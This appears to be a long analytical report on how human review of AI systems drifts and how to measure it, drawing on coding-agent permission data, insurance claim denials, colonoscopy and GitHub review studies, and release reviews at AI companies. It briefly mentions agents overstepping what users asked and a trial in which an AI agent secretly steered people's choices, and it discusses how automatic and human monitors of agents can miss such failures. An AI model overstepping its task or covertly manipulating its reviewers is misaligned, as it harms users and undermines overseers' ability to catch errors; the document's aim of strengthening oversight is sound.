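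As hit rates approached 100%, screeners' scores also became harder to tell apart, so reliability fell. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more of the easy images when the average nears 90%. That would spread the scores out again, but hit rates from before and after the change would not be directly comparable, because a fall might only mean that the new images were harder. An airport could partly distinguish harder images from worse detection by giving new images to some screeners and old ones to others in the same month, then swapping the sets.

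The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers in the United States, required airports to send their test-image results to a national database. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, some airports failed to do so in fiscal years 2009 to 2014. GAO blamed incompatible software and the lack of an automatic upload. TSA officials also told GAO that they did not systematically analyze the results for national trends, so a gradual national decline could have gone unnoticed even where the data were complete.

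## What records of human review of AI show so far

Airports can estimate how many threats their screeners miss by adding test images to the ordinary workload. In AI review, a person checks an AI system's output or proposed action before it takes effect. Published records of these reviews rarely include comparable tests. They mostly show how often people approved something or how long they spent on it. Many operators still depend on these checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps, using software tools), 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

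Most published records of human review of AI cover a single period. Like a first cockpit audit, they can show low scrutiny but not drift. The main exceptions are usage figures for a coding agent and a study of colonoscopy, but in both, something other than people's care or skill may have changed.

### Permission prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs programs on a user's behalf. Until August 2026, by default it asked most subscribers for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. When the agent presented a plan instead of a single command, users rejected it 39% of the time.

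Users of the same product therefore object to plans far more often than to commands. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through without reading. That is plausible, but most commands are routine and deserve approval, while a plan gives users much more to disagree with, so the approval rate alone can't distinguish careful users from careless ones.

The figure can't show a trend either. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put it at 93%, but Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either number or which users and months each covers. The four-point difference may therefore have nothing to do with how carefully people read.

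Anthropic has also published figures that do compare different times or levels of experience. Three of the four comparisons below come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and the last comes from its August announcement. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and a shell command is a typed instruction to the computer's operating system.)

| Measure | Earlier or less experienced | Later or more experienced | Another possible reason for the change |
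|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with fully automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) | Heavy users may have been different from the start |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% | Users who approve automatically have no prompts to reject |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) | The agent's success on the hardest tasks doubled |
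| Users with a rule that allows shell commands without asking | About 45% | 49.5% (June 2026) | Old rules stay in force until the user deletes them |

The figures for experience include only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the tool more than others from their first week, in which case the rise partly reflects which users kept using it. To measure drift, Anthropic would need to follow the same users from their first session to their 750th.

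Anthropic interprets the two rising curves as a possible change in how users supervise, rather than a decline in supervision. New users approve each action and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, is consistent with this interpretation. Developers who watched the agent's output and interrupted when needed reviewed approval requests less closely.

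But users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, which its own AI sorted by cause, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. The interruption rate shows that experienced users are still present, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous actions they stop.

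The rules for shell commands are the closest thing to drift in these data. Each rule permanently removes a check that the default settings would have required. The share of users with such a rule was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, which implies the earlier figure of 45%. Most of the rules were broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers much the same in practice.

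Users switch off approvals knowingly, so the change is less hidden than a skipped cockpit check, but it may be well hidden from everyone else. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. A team without such a log would have trouble finding out how many approvals its members had switched off.

### Insurance denials signed in batches

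Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had an unusually exact record of how fast its reviewers worked. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that the company's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

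The software behind these denials, called PxDx, compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. This is a simple matching rule and not AI in the current sense, but the doctors had the same role as people who review AI output. Laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds.

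Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. It also said it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further.

The time record is strong evidence that scrutiny was low, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but it is not evidence of drift. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system more than a decade earlier, said that PxDx denials were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse". He thought reviewing each one manually would be an administrative hassle and require many more doctors.

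These claims may never have had a more careful review from which practice could drift. Before PxDx, Cigna found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to examine them. In 2014 it was paying every claim for one kind of nerve test without looking at the file. Officials estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added it, so claims for the test went from having no review to having a nominal one.

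Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. Several years of these scorecards could show whether the doctors had become faster, but the published figures cover only two months. They also omit how many claims the software approved and how many denials were wrong. Appeals would reveal few of the errors, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient, a doctor whose $350 blood test Cigna had called unnecessary, lost his first appeal and then won before an outside reviewer seven months after the test.

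Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they say they are challenging the denial of thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, while allowing the patients to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* adds that he agreed with Cigna that three of the named patients had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

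By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask to represent a wider class. The schedule then in force set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut and shares witnesses and document searches with this one.

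### Prescribing alerts that doctors dismiss

Medicine has kept records of this kind for much longer. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an unsuitable dose, and it records whether the doctor changes the order or overrides the warning. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules. A doctor who has stopped reading them will override nearly all of them, so inattention shows up as a high override rate, not as a high approval rate as it does with permission prompts.

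Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed the early studies and found override rates from 49% to 96%. The studies covered different hospitals, software and types of alert, so the range reflects differences between these systems more than any change in doctors' behaviour.

A high override rate may also be a reasonable response to poor alerts. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, examined 157,483 alerts and found that prescribers had overridden 52.6% of them. The researchers judged a sample of the overrides and considered about 53% of them appropriate. The appropriate share ranged from 92% for allergy warnings to 12% for warnings about doses for patients with poor kidney function.

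Most records of AI review lack that second step. The override rate alone would have shown only that doctors disagreed with the software about half the time. By checking individual cases, the researchers found that doctors were usually right to ignore one kind of warning and usually wrong to ignore another. But the result is an average over the period studied, so it doesn't show whether the doctors had once paid more attention to the kidney warnings.

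### Colonoscopy without AI, before and after AI arrived

Four Polish endoscopy centres provide one of the few measurements from both before and after the introduction of AI. At the end of 2021, they began using software that marks possible growths on the video while a doctor examines the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

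Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the earlier period and 22.4% of 648 patients in the later period. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who had become used to the software's help were less attentive or less skilled without it.

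The study was observational and had no comparison group of similar centres without AI. The later months were also winter months during the pandemic, when different patients may have come in. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but patients can differ in many other ways. Workload is another possible cause. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the later period, counting those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, and hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas.

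The examinations with AI make the result harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those 734 patients, also below the original 28.4%. Perhaps the doctors had lost skill and the software made up for only part of the loss. But the same pattern would appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors were working faster and the software helped a little.

This is a change over time, so it is closer to drift than the Cigna figures are. It measures how well doctors work alone, not how carefully they check the software, but a doctor who has become worse at spotting adenomas is less likely to notice one that the software misses. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose skill. Monthly rates for each doctor over a longer period would show whether detection fell suddenly when the software arrived, which would point towards a change in patients or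 workload, or declined gradually as doctors used it.

### Experiments with seeded faults

In a test like the airport's, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

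About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. The drop could reflect declining attention, but it could also reflect differences between the two groups, since each tester saw only one such command. Someone who clicks quickly will reach 50 prompts sooner and may have been careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't give the size of either group. Even if attention did decline, it did so within one session and might have recovered by the next morning.

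The testers had no code of their own to lose, so ordinary users may do better than 13.6%. But users at home also have no examiner, which may make them do worse. Anthropic used the result to support making auto mode the default in August 2026, so it had an interest in a low figure for human reviewers. Its earlier post is more cautious. It describes a test in which auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

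Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. An AI grader found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

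*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, shows where in the process reviewers fail. In it, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent fault that the checks did not detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

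In one task the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance was not zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 attempts with a silent fault and a usable result got towards such a test.

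| Stage | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| Participant did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Checking produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
| Participant recognised the fault | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults by other routes, so they resolved 28 of the 71 (39%). Nearly everyone did something that an activity log would record as checking. The largest drop was between doing some checking and checking the right thing. In five attempts, the participant had the evidence on the screen but did not see what it meant.

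Participants usually didn't realize they had left the fault in place. In 34 of the 43 attempts where this happened, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although part of the extra time must have gone into repairing it. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did, but advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent faults, compared with 17% for beginners.

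The participants improved over the session, resolving 10 of 36 silent faults in the first three tasks and 18 of 35 in the last three, after the researchers had shown them their earlier results. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Anthropic's testers, who apparently did worse as their sessions went on, had received no such feedback. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but a reviewer in an ordinary job is usually closer to the testers' position, because nobody reports the faults the reviewer missed.

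Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for an effect of the visible failures. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This would mean that a single correct task is enough to make people relax, but the second group contained only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants resolved about the same share of silent faults before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). The 40% figure corresponds to 14 resolved faults, while the two groups add up to 13, and one more resolved fault would double the smaller group's rate.

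Experiments like this one probably overstate how well people review AI in normal work, because they contain so many faults. Two thirds of the tasks in this study had a fault. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 7 of the 18 actions an agent attempted for each participant went beyond its task. Baggage screeners miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. If the same is true of people who review code and commands, they will catch a smaller share of faults that appear once a month.

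Experiments are also too short to show drift. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) had 80 volunteers make 12 approval decisions each, which is enough to compare four ways of presenting a request. A regular user of a coding agent may make 12 such decisions in a morning, and the habits that matter for drift form over hundreds of sessions.

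## How drift in AI review could be measured

Measuring drift requires following the same reviewers through months of ordinary work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did this with public records from GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to software and others review them. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

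Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything.

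Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload. They argue that if reviewers had only gained justified trust in the agents, they would have inspected the code as closely as before and left as many comments. That argument is weak, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on, and the agents' makers updated the agents during 2025. Nobody measured how often the code was wrong, so the results could reflect drift or a sensible response to better AI.

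A monitoring programme could fill that gap by combining automatic records of every review, as in FDM, with trained observers who watch a sample of ordinary sessions, as in LOSA. For each review, the software would store the AI's version and output, when the reviewer opened the output, what supporting evidence they opened, and their decision and reason. Analysts should keep the raw records, as the business-jet programme did, in case the definitions change.

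### Rejections compared with the AI's errors

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs in a quarter and 4% of them are wrong, while reviewers reject 0.5%. That makes 400 errors and 50 rejections. If every rejection is correct, the reviewers catch 50 of the 400 errors, or 12.5%. The actual share could be much lower, because reviewers who rejected 50 outputs at random would catch only about two errors.

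The 4% error rate has to be measured independently of the review. Experts could check a random sample of outputs without seeing what the reviewers decided. If they find 20 errors in 500 outputs, the true error rate is probably between 2.6% and 6.1%, so the ceiling is between about 8% and 19%. The estimate is rough, but any ceiling in that range would be alarming.

Experts can estimate the actual catch rate by checking the rejections and a sample of the approvals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing approvals this way to look for rubber-stamping. Suppose 40 of the 50 rejections were right, and the experts find 18 errors in a random sample of 500 approved outputs. That 3.6% error rate implies about 358 errors among all 9,950 approved outputs, so the catch rate is 40/(40 + 358), or about 10%.

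Overrides may become less frequent because the AI has improved, so *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes comparing them with the AI's measured error rate. Dividing the rejection rate by the error rate gives a ceiling on the share of errors that reviewers catch. If errors fall from 4% to 1% while rejections fall from 2% to 0.5%, the ceiling stays at 50%, and the fall in rejections is no sign of drift. If errors stay at 4% while rejections fall by the same amount, the ceiling drops from 50% to 12.5%.

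An AI system may eventually be good enough that nobody needs to review it, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule for deciding when. If an error rate of q is acceptable, a team should check about 3/q outputs in a row without finding an error before it stops reviewing that kind of task. As with the years without a collision at Reagan National, a run that long would occur only about 5% of the time if the true error rate were q. An acceptable rate of 1% therefore requires about 300 clean checks. In the paper's own example, 140 clean briefs put the error rate below 2.1%, although the briefs were not fully independent because they came from only 20 packets of material. A team would also have to restart the count when the AI model changes.

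### Catch rates on seeded faults

Audits of approved outputs are slow because experts have to find errors that nobody has marked. Seeded faults are quicker to score. Suppose reviewers catch 150 of 200 seeded faults in one quarter (75%) and 120 of 200 in the next (60%). The standard error of the difference is

√(0.75 × 0.25/200 + 0.60 × 0.40/200) ≈ 0.046

so the drop of 15 percentage points is 3.2 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. With 20 faults in each quarter, the same percentages would mean 15 catches and then 12. The standard error would be about 0.146 and the drop only one standard error, so it would be very weak evidence of any change.

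A team needs about 150 seeded faults per quarter to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size. If one item in 100 is a seeded fault, that takes 15,000 reviews. A small team would have to pool data from several quarters, so it would learn about drift later.

As with baggage screeners, the results are much more reliable for teams than for individuals. If ten reviewers share the 200 faults, each sees about 20, and a reviewer who catches 75% on average would score 60% or lower by chance in about one quarter out of every ten. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest that a missed fault could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break does little harm if the miss was bad luck, but compulsory retraining would be hard to justify on so little evidence.

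Seeded faults can mislead in the same ways as test images in baggage screening, by being too easy or too familiar. Ghanem proposes a ratio that would show how serious this is:

ρ = miss rate on the AI's own faults / miss rate on seeded faults

The team in these examples misses 25% of seeded faults but 90% of the AI's own, so its ratio is 0.90/0.25, or 3.6. A manager who saw only that the team catches 75% of seeded faults would badly overestimate the protection that review provides. The test's designers can aim for a ratio close to 1 by seeding the kinds of error that audits find. Ghanem expects the ratio to be higher when reviewers see the AI's verdict before recording their own, but has not tested this.

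### Review time and queue length

Falling review time may be a sign of drift, but the usual measure can mislead because it includes time spent waiting for a reviewer. In the GitHub data, the median time between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while the number of comments fell. Yu and colleagues think the changes were mostly waiting in a queue, though a manager might have concluded that reviewers were taking more care. The software should therefore record active time, from when the reviewer opens the item to the decision, excluding idle periods.

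Active time still has to be compared with the length and difficulty of the work. If the median review falls from six minutes to four while the median change falls from 300 lines to 200, reviewers are still covering 50 lines a minute. Difficulty is harder to measure, so analysts would have to compare similar tasks or ask experts to rate the difficulty of a sample. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review time that does not grow as the agent's work becomes more complex.

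Some reviewers are also fast because they are good, but approvals that are too fast for anyone to have read the material are less ambiguous. At 250 words a minute, a 750-word document takes three minutes to read, so an approval after ten seconds means the reviewer relied on something else. This measure would have flagged Cigna's denials at 1.2 seconds each, but it would miss a reviewer who leaves the document open while doing other work.

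Faster review can also look like a gain in productivity. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers who overrated the AI spent 21 fewer minutes checking each draft. They also let through more errors, which added an average of 135 minutes of later work per draft, at 600 minutes per error.

The length of the queue helps show whether reviewers have enough time, but a queue can also stay stable because reviewers are spending less time on each item. Suppose five reviewers each have six hours a day, or 1,800 minutes in total. If 120 items arrive each day, they can spend an average of 15 minutes on each. If arrivals rise to 180 and the queue does not grow, they must be spending an average of ten minutes or less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this kind of saturation can set in unnoticed long before anything fails.

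A sudden rise in work is easier to see. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. At that pace, people would take 100 weeks to review 5,000 flags from a serious incident, although the company could presumably work faster in an emergency. The paper proposes measuring separately the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Measuring only the time until the review began would have made the response look much faster than it was.

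A company can shorten the review queue by asking people for fewer decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of reviewer fatigue to argue that sending a person 500 actions a day can be less safe than sending five. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft favours sending people only the actions that are uncertain or have a higher impact. This is plausible, but a company that does this must keep auditing a sample of the actions that people no longer see. Otherwise its catch rate could improve only because it has stopped counting errors in those actions.

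### Evidence opened and reasons given

A reviewer can't find a fault without looking at the part of the work that reveals it. In *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 missed errors came from reviews where they never looked at such a line. The reviewers seem to have been language models following a prompt, so people may do worse. Some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had the evidence on the screen and still missed the fault.

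The designer of a seeded fault knows which file or line reveals it, so the software can record whether the reviewer viewed that file or line. Among reviewers who missed the fault, this separates those who never looked from those who looked and did not understand. A shorter queue might help the first group, while the second needs better training or a clearer display.

Reviewers sometimes have no useful evidence to open. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effects. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain anything. If reviewers rarely open evidence for such prompts, the software may be at fault.

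*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers give a written reason when they agree with the AI as well as when they disagree. Analysts could track the share of approvals that repeat an earlier reason word for word. A rising share suggests that writing the reason has become a formality, but it could also mean that more cases are routine. Reviewers could defeat the measure by having an AI write a different paragraph each time. It would be better to check whether the reasons mention something specific to the output, but someone would have to read a sample of them.

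Reviewers could adapt to any of these signals if managers turned them into targets. They might reject harmless outputs to raise the override rate, or click on every file to show they had opened the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues call this risk Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once it becomes a target. The audit of approved outputs is the hardest signal to manipulate, because reviewers don't know which approvals the experts will check. The other signals are safer for choosing what to investigate next than for scoring people.

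### Agreement between reviewers

A team can also give the same output to two reviewers who do not see each other's decisions. The raw share of agreement is misleading when nearly everything gets approved, so researchers usually correct it for chance with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two reviewers each approve 97% of outputs and agree on 95% of them. They would agree on 0.97² + 0.03², or 94.2%, of outputs by chance, so kappa is only 0.14. When one of them rejects an output, the other also rejects it only one time in six.

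Reviewers can disagree without being careless. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers who judged the risk of 125 agent actions agreed moderately (kappa 0.52), and the paper concludes that no single correct answer exists for such judgements. The experts in the audits may also disagree about what counts as an error, so seeded faults should be clear-cut, such as a refund that the code leaves out of a customer's balance.

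High agreement between reviewers can be a worse sign than low agreement, because two reviewers who approve everything without reading it will always agree. A team that sees agreement rise should check whether its catch rate on seeded faults has also risen.

### Watching ordinary review sessions

Suppose the log shows that a reviewer approved a long software change after 40 seconds without opening the test results. She may have run the tests on her own computer the day before, or she may have had 30 more changes to approve before going home. The log would be the same in both cases, but an observer can tell them apart by talking to her afterwards.

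With permission, observers could sit beside reviewers or watch a shared screen, and record what they see on an adapted LOSA form. A misleading summary or a deadline would count as a threat, and a departure from the written review procedure would count as an error. Observing fifty randomly chosen sessions would reveal common habits but not rare ones, as in a cockpit audit. Pairs of observers should code some of the same sessions independently and publish how often they agree.

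Reviewers, like pilots, will probably take more care while somebody is watching, and the automatic records can show how much more. If the same reviewers average six minutes per item in observed sessions and three minutes otherwise, the observers are seeing more careful work than usual.

### Which proposals anyone has tested

Most of these signals appear in proposals from 2025 and 2026, but hardly anyone has tested them on reviewers at work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) list 14 measures for AI companies. Of the measures that concern oversight, they judge that counting defects by level of review would take the most effort. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) count oversight as effective only if it makes harm both less likely and less severe.

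*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) describes human review as a safeguard that a drug company must validate like any other part of its process. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) treats monitoring people and AI together as a control problem, in which auditors watch for drift and governing bodies step in when a measure passes its limit.

| Proposal | What analysts would measure or check | Testing so far |
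|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Long runs of approvals and each reviewer's trend | Measured trends in real reviews, but did not test the proposed alarms |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Time, overrides, requests for evidence, planted errors | None |
| Ghanem | Seeded catch rate, overrides against AI errors, judgement before verdict | None |
| Chan and colleagues | Defects by level of review, AI's role in major decisions | None |
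| Pistillo and colleagues | Seeded flaws that pass both monitors and people, time to remedy | None on human reviewers |
| Gaube and colleagues | Who monitors, who can intervene and how | Filled in a template for several fields |
| Burugupalli and colleagues | Whether human checks work within a whole process | Applied to four drug-development tasks |
| Basir | Continuous checks against preset limits | Illustrative cases only |

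The alarm for long runs of approvals shows why testing matters. At the 36.8% approval rate in the GitHub data, ten given reviews would all be approvals by chance about once in 22,000 times, so a run of ten is worth investigating. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and at that rate ten decisions in a row are all approvals 74% of the time, so the same alarm would sound constantly.

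Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research report that Apollo seeded failures into records of real agent activity to see which ones automatic reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI missed. They know of no published test of the people who handle what those automatic reviewers flag. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of that human step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is the nearest equivalent, but it tested users' approval of commands, not the company's own safety reviewers.

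### Protecting reviewers and choosing a gatekeeper

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that logging reviewers' behaviour is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. Employers would be strongly tempted to do so because the log also records how many items each person handled. Reviewers who expect this would have good reason to work quickly and hide their doubts, which would make the data least reliable where the problem was worst.

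An employer can make monitoring less intrusive by recording only what happens inside the review software. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded participants' gaze and heart activity. Volunteers can agree to that for a short experiment, but an employer could learn most of what it needs from active time, evidence opened and responses to seeded faults. Managers should see results for whole teams, with reviewers identified by code in the data. In Europe, data protection law would still apply, because a coded record remains personal data while somebody can link it to a name.

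The agreement should rule out using the data for discipline, pay or productivity targets, with narrow exceptions such as falsifying a record or knowingly approving something dangerous. It should also cover reviewers' ordinary incentives. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the AI not hurt a reviewer's career by lowering their measured throughput. If a company promises not to punish missed faults but promotes the people who clear the most items, reviewers will try to clear more items.

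The reviewers' union could choose the gatekeeper, or the reviewers could elect one if they have no union. A university could also do the job, as the University of Texas did for the first cockpit audits. The gatekeeper should not be the reviewers' manager or anyone responsible for launching the product, since both may gain from quick approval. When people use a coding agent at home, the company that makes it holds the records and may want to show that manual approval works badly. Outside researchers with access to coded records could check the company's conclusions.

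### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that Article 12 requires continuing record-keeping for these systems and Article 14 requires measures for human oversight. These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market.

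Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret its outputs, and override or stop it. They are also expected to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate for reviewers. A company could therefore keep complete logs and provide a working stop button without knowing whether its reviewers catch anything. A regulator might not accept that as effective oversight, but would need something like a seeded test or an audit of approvals to show that it wasn't.

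### Release reviews inside AI companies

AI companies also use human review to decide whether a new model is safe to release. According to Pistillo and colleagues, senior staff at the leading companies still make these decisions, but AI agents now summarise and analyse much of the safety testing that informs them.

Such decisions are too rare for most of the statistics above. If a company approves 12 releases in a year and none turns out to be a mistake, the true rate of mistaken approvals could still be as high as 22%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no mistakes is about 5% (0.78^12). If the reviewers reject all four flawed proposals in a seeded test, their true catch rate could be as low as 47%. Somebody therefore has to read the file on every decision.

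A few counts can help that reader decide what to ask. The releases in this table are invented.

| | Release A | Release B | Release C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations planned | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Finished before sign-off | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| Exceptions granted | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Launch delayed | Two weeks | No | No |

Release C had fewer evaluations than release B, and its completion record is perfect only because the company removed six from the plan. Release B looks the worst because the company finished only 85% of its planned evaluations. Removing evaluations from the plan is the kind of drift Vaughan described at NASA, and an analyst can detect it only by comparing each plan with earlier ones. The company may have had a good reason, such as every recent model having passed those six tests easily, but it should have to write that reason down before testing starts.

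The number of exceptions also needs careful interpretation, because it will fall if reviewers become stricter or if the company relaxes the rule so that nobody needs one. The file should show who granted each exception, why, and whether staff later finished the missing work.

A year without a refused or delayed launch could mean that reviewers approve whatever reaches them. It could also mean that teams hold back weak models until they are ready, in which case the review may be working well. To tell the difference, the company would have to record which models teams withdrew before the review meeting and what conditions reviewers attached to approvals.

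Chan and colleagues propose surveying people after every high-stakes decision about how they used AI and how much oversight they exercised. They consider this one of the easiest measures to start with. The answers would show what reviewers believe they checked, which may not be accurate.

Pistillo and colleagues would go further and measure how often people override deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents. They cite a trial in which 86% of people's choices matched the option their AI agent was secretly promoting, though they don't say how often people would have chosen it anyway. The gatekeeper could run this test as a rehearsal, since putting a false safety result into a real release decision would be reckless. The rehearsal could use an old file in which, for example, the summary reports a pass but the attached data show a failure. Senior staff would know it was a rehearsal and would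 probably read more carefully than usual, so a poor result would be more informative than a good one.

Each reviewer could also write down a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation or hearing from colleagues, as both Ghanem and Mitchell et al. suggest for reviewers in general. With five reviewers and 12 releases a year, this would produce 60 judgements annually. They would not be independent, but they would show whether anyone had doubts and what happened to those doubts in the meeting.

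Coded identities offer little protection here, because everyone in the company knows who signs off on a release. These reviewers also need less protection than ordinary staff. They have more power, and their company may gain a great deal from a quick launch, so there is a stronger case for letting outsiders examine their decisions.

An external auditor would be a better gatekeeper than anyone inside the company, provided the auditor can see the whole file. Pistillo and colleagues describe the limits of voluntary access. In what they call the most extensive independent assessment so far, by the evaluation group METR at Anthropic, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and one planned check was dropped midway. California and New York require leading AI companies to publish safety frameworks and reports, but existing laws mostly don't require companies to detail how far they have handed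 these decisions to AI.

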